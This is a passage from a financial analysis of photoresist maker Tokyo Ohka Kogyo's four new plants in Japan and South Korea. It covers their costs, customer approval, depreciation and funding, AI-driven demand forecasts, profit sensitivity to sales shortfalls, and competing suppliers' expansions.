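| Aso Kumamoto site, Japan | high-purity chemicals | about ¥13 billion | – | completed June 2024 | TSMC, Sony |
| Incheon, South Korea | inspection | about ¥7 billion | – | completed 2025 | Samsung, SK hynix |
| Koriyama, Japan | photoresist | over ¥20 billion | July 2024 | under construction in August 2026, due that year | no major AI chip plant |
| Pyeongtaek, South Korea | high-purity chemicals | about ¥12 billion | August 2025 | completion ceremony September 15, 2026 | Samsung |

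The costs come from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's (TOK's) August 2026 presentation, and most of the dates come from its March 2026 securities report. TOK gives no capacity figure for Koriyama or Pyeongtaek because it says the increase is hard to calculate. The explanation is plausible for a plant that makes many products in batches, but without a figure outsiders can't work out how much more TOK will be able to sell.

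### The four projects

The Aso Kumamoto site is on the southern island of Kyushu. TSMC's first factory there mostly makes older kinds of chips for products such as cameras and cars, so AI has little effect on its demand for chemicals.

The new Aso site may have been slow to enter service. It cost about ¥13 billion, but at the end of 2025 Tokyo Ohka Kogyo valued the buildings and equipment at its two Aso locations at ¥2.5 billion in total. The ¥2.5 billion excludes assets the company still counted as under construction, which suggests that much of the new plant was not yet in regular use 18 months after completion. Subsidies could also explain part of the gap, because Japanese companies may deduct them from a plant's recorded value.

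The Incheon building is for inspection and adds no production lines. It belongs to TOK's Korean subsidiary, whose Incheon plant makes photoresist and other electronic functional materials. Better testing could still increase that plant's sales, because the most advanced resists have the strictest limits on defects.

The new plant in Koriyama, Fukushima prefecture, is the most expensive of the four. TOK has made materials in the city since 1994. It calls the new building the world's largest for making photoresist, but doesn't say whether it means floor space or output. By the end of 2025, TOK had paid ¥12.6 billion of a planned ¥20.0 billion.

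The Pyeongtaek project consists of a production building, a warehouse and supporting facilities. TOK had paid only ¥3.7 billion of the ¥12.0 billion by the end of 2025 and expected to finish in 2027, so the completion ceremony came earlier than planned, although TOK may still have equipment to install. *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea* (Cheng, 2026) gives the plant's cost as 101 billion won ($73.1 million), which is roughly in line with TOK's figure in yen. Samsung makes DRAM at one of its largest chip complexes in the same city, so this plant has a clearer link to AI than the one in Kumamoto.

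None of the four new plants is in Taiwan, TOK's largest market. TOK already has two plants there, which opened in 2014 and 2016, and it can also supply Taiwanese customers from Japan.

### Plans with few details

TOK has also bought 90,794 square meters of land at Koriyama for another plant. Its existing site there covers 165,764 square meters, so the purchase increases its land at Koriyama by about 55%. In its August presentation, TOK did not say what the new plant would make, what it would cost or when construction would start.

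TOK set up a US subsidiary, TOKCCAZ, in May 2022, but TOK's securities report lists no plant for it. The only American facilities listed belong to another subsidiary, which makes both of TOK's main product groups in Oregon.

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo will form a joint venture with AIMECHATEC, a Japanese equipment maker, according to Eastmoney's *日本半导体光刻胶生产商东京应化工业与AIMECHATEC将成立合资企业* (2026), a one-sentence wire report of October 20. The report gives no purpose, size or location, so there is no basis for counting the venture as new capacity.

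### Distance from customers

Both of the new high-purity chemical plants are close to chip factories, while the new resist building is not. The likely reason is the cost of transport. Chip factories use developers and thinners in bulk, and these liquids cost much less per liter than advanced resist, so freight is a larger share of their price. Longer journeys also tend to involve more transfers between containers, each of which risks contamination. Nearby plants can also deliver sooner if a factory suddenly needs more.

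Resist is easier to export because coating a wafer takes only a few milliliters and the price per liter is high enough to cover temperature-controlled shipping. TOK can therefore make large amounts in one place and spread the cost of testing equipment over more sales.

Being near customers still has some value for resist, because they ask for small changes to suit their own processes. TOK says its sales engineers' contact with users is an important source of information for research, and it develops products in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States as well as Japan.

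Concentration also has a drawback, because an earthquake in Kumamoto could stop both the chip factories and the plant that supplies them. Kumamoto had severe earthquakes in 2016 and has an active volcano, Mount Aso. TOK named eruptions and major earthquakes among the serious risks it worked on in 2025.

### Customer approval

A finished resist line does not earn money at once, because chip makers normally have to approve the line as well as the product, even if TOK already makes the same resist elsewhere. Small differences in raw materials, pipes or filters can leave traces of metal in the resist or slightly change how it reacts to light. On the finest layers, that could ruin chips that have already gone through hundreds of steps.

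TOK first makes trial batches of resist on the new line. The customer coats test wafers with them, then compares the width of the printed lines and the number of defects with those from its current supply. If the results match, the customer tries the resist on a limited number of production wafers and waits to see whether the finished chips work. This process can take many months. Until it ends, TOK pays for staff and materials without regular sales from the line, and depreciation starts once the equipment enters service.

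The Koriyama and Pyeongtaek plants are therefore unlikely to have contributed much to sales in 2026, so the growth forecast for that year must come almost entirely from plants that TOK already had.

### Spending and funding

| Billions of yen | FY2025 | FY2026, forecast of August 6, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 28.7 | 35.6 | +24% |
| Share of sales | 12.1% | 12.2% | |
| Depreciation | 8.8 | 11.6 | +32% |
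| Share of sales | 3.7% | 4.0% | |

Capital spending stayed at about 12% of sales in both years. That is about three times depreciation, so depreciation will keep rising for several years even if TOK approves no new projects.

At the end of 2025, TOK had a combined ¥15.7 billion left to pay on its two unfinished projects, Koriyama and Pyeongtaek, which is less than half of its 2026 budget. The August presentation does not itemize the rest, which could include land, laboratory equipment and replacements for old machinery. TOK spent ¥15.0 billion in the first half of 2026, so it would have to spend ¥20.6 billion in the second half to reach its forecast.

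TOK's operations brought in ¥35.2 billion of cash in 2025, ¥9.9 billion more than it spent on investments, but it still increased its bonds and long-term loans by ¥10 billion each. After paying dividends and buying back shares, it ended the year with ¥69.2 billion in cash, up ¥12.9 billion. It seems to have borrowed early for the heavier spending to come. TOK lists loans as a source of funding for both Koriyama and Pyeongtaek, and bonds only for Koriyama.

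The margin was narrower in the first half of 2026. Operating cash flow of ¥21.6 billion covered the ¥17.3 billion TOK paid for plants and equipment, but the remaining ¥4.4 billion did not cover ¥7.8 billion of dividends to TOK's shareholders and outside investors in its subsidiaries. This shortfall is not a sign of financial trouble, because TOK has little debt and could borrow more. Shareholders' equity still funded about 68% of its assets at the end of 2025.

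### The case for building

TOK supports its plans with the AI server forecast it based on Fuji Chimera's data, shown here in full:

| Year | AI servers (thousands) | Growth | Increase (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,010 | – | – |
| 2025 | 2,700 | +34% | 690 |
| 2026 | 3,260 | +21% | 560 |
| 2027 | 4,220 | +29% | 960 |
| 2028 | 5,100 | +21% | 880 |
| 2029 | 5,800 | +14% | 700 |
| 2030 | 6,160 | +6% | 360 |

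The market would triple in six years. The largest increases come in 2027 and 2028, which suits the Koriyama and Pyeongtaek plants, since both should be in service by then. The land at Koriyama looks riskier. If TOK began building there in 2027 and took about two years, as it has with the current building, it would be seeking customer approval for the new plant in 2029 and selling from it when the market is growing most slowly in the period.

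Slower growth would not leave the plants idle, because yearly volumes would still peak in 2030. The forecast is a rough guide to demand for TOK's products, since it counts servers rather than the materials used to make them.

TOK's recent output is better evidence that it needs more room. The value of its production rose 16.4% in 2025, to ¥157.2 billion, and it reported no major idle facilities. Part of that increase could reflect more expensive products, and TOK does not publish how fully it uses its plants, but a company growing at this rate would eventually run out of space.

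The four projects appear to need only modest additional sales to justify their cost. In the July forecast for 2026, EBITDA is about 25% of sales. At that margin, the projects would earn back their ¥52 billion in ten years, before tax and interest, if they added about ¥21 billion to annual sales. TOK expected its sales to grow by ¥54 billion in 2026. This comparison makes the new plants look somewhat better than they are, because they earn a return only on sales that the old ones could not have supplied.

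### If sales fall short

Depreciation makes a sales shortfall reduce profit more, because TOK must record it however little a plant produces. The following example starts from the July forecast for FY2026 and assumes that all costs except depreciation fall in proportion to sales. In the last row, depreciation also rises by ¥2.8 billion, the same increase TOK expects in 2026.

| Billions of yen | Sales | EBITDA | Depreciation | Operating income | Change from forecast |
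|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July forecast | 291.0 | 72.2 | 11.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Sales 10% lower | 261.9 | 65.0 | 11.6 | 53.4 | −12% |
| Sales 10% lower, depreciation higher | 261.9 | 65.0 | 14.4 | 50.6 | −17% |

At the current level of depreciation, a 10% fall in sales would reduce operating income by only 12%. After another year of new plants, the same fall in sales would reduce it by 17%. Even without a downturn, TOK would need about ¥11 billion of extra sales, or 4% growth, to cover the additional ¥2.8 billion of depreciation.

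A real downturn would reduce profit more than in the example, as the 2023 slump did, because staff and research costs are largely fixed too. If TOK lowered its business plans, it might also have to write down the value of a plant, which would reduce net profit further.

New equipment has hurt profits at Toyo Gosei, a smaller Japanese maker of photoresist ingredients, even as its sales have risen. Its sales grew 4.6% in the first nine months of its fiscal year to March 2026, but its operating income fell 32.5%, according to a summary of its results on japanir.jp. The main causes were depreciation on large new equipment for advanced chip materials and higher fixed costs, such as staff. TOK is better protected because its margin is higher. It forecasts operating income of 21% of sales for 2026, compared with only about 7% at Toyo Gosei in those nine months, so a similar rise in costs relative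 to sales would take a much smaller share of TOK's profit.

### Rivals are building too

Other suppliers are also expanding to meet AI demand. Fujifilm, which also makes photoresist, opened a ¥7 billion building in Oita, Japan, in August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Fujifilm expands key chip material output to capture AI demand* (2026). The building will triple the factory's output of cleaners that remove particles from polished wafers, but it adds no photoresist capacity.

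A new venture between Formosa Plastics of Taiwan and Daicel of Japan competes more directly with TOK, which sells photoresist thinner. The two companies plan to produce thinner as well, according to Focus Taiwan's *Formosa Plastics, Japan's Daicel form semiconductor related joint venture* (2026).

A new owner for JSR could also change competition in resist. On November 9, 2026, Mitsui Chemicals announced a deal to buy the company, according to *(Update) Mitsui Chemicals Announces Deal to Acquire JSR* (2026). The purchase itself would add no capacity, but a large chemical group could pay for new plants.

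If all these companies have planned for the same customers, some will have more capacity than they can use. They would then have a reason to cut prices, since even low-priced sales bring in some money from a plant they have already paid for. This risk seems greater in high-purity chemicals than in advanced resist. Few companies can make EUV resist, and approval is slow. Thinners and cleaners must also pass tests, but they are easier to substitute. TOK has put about ¥25 billion, nearly half the cost of its four projects, into high-purity chemicals.
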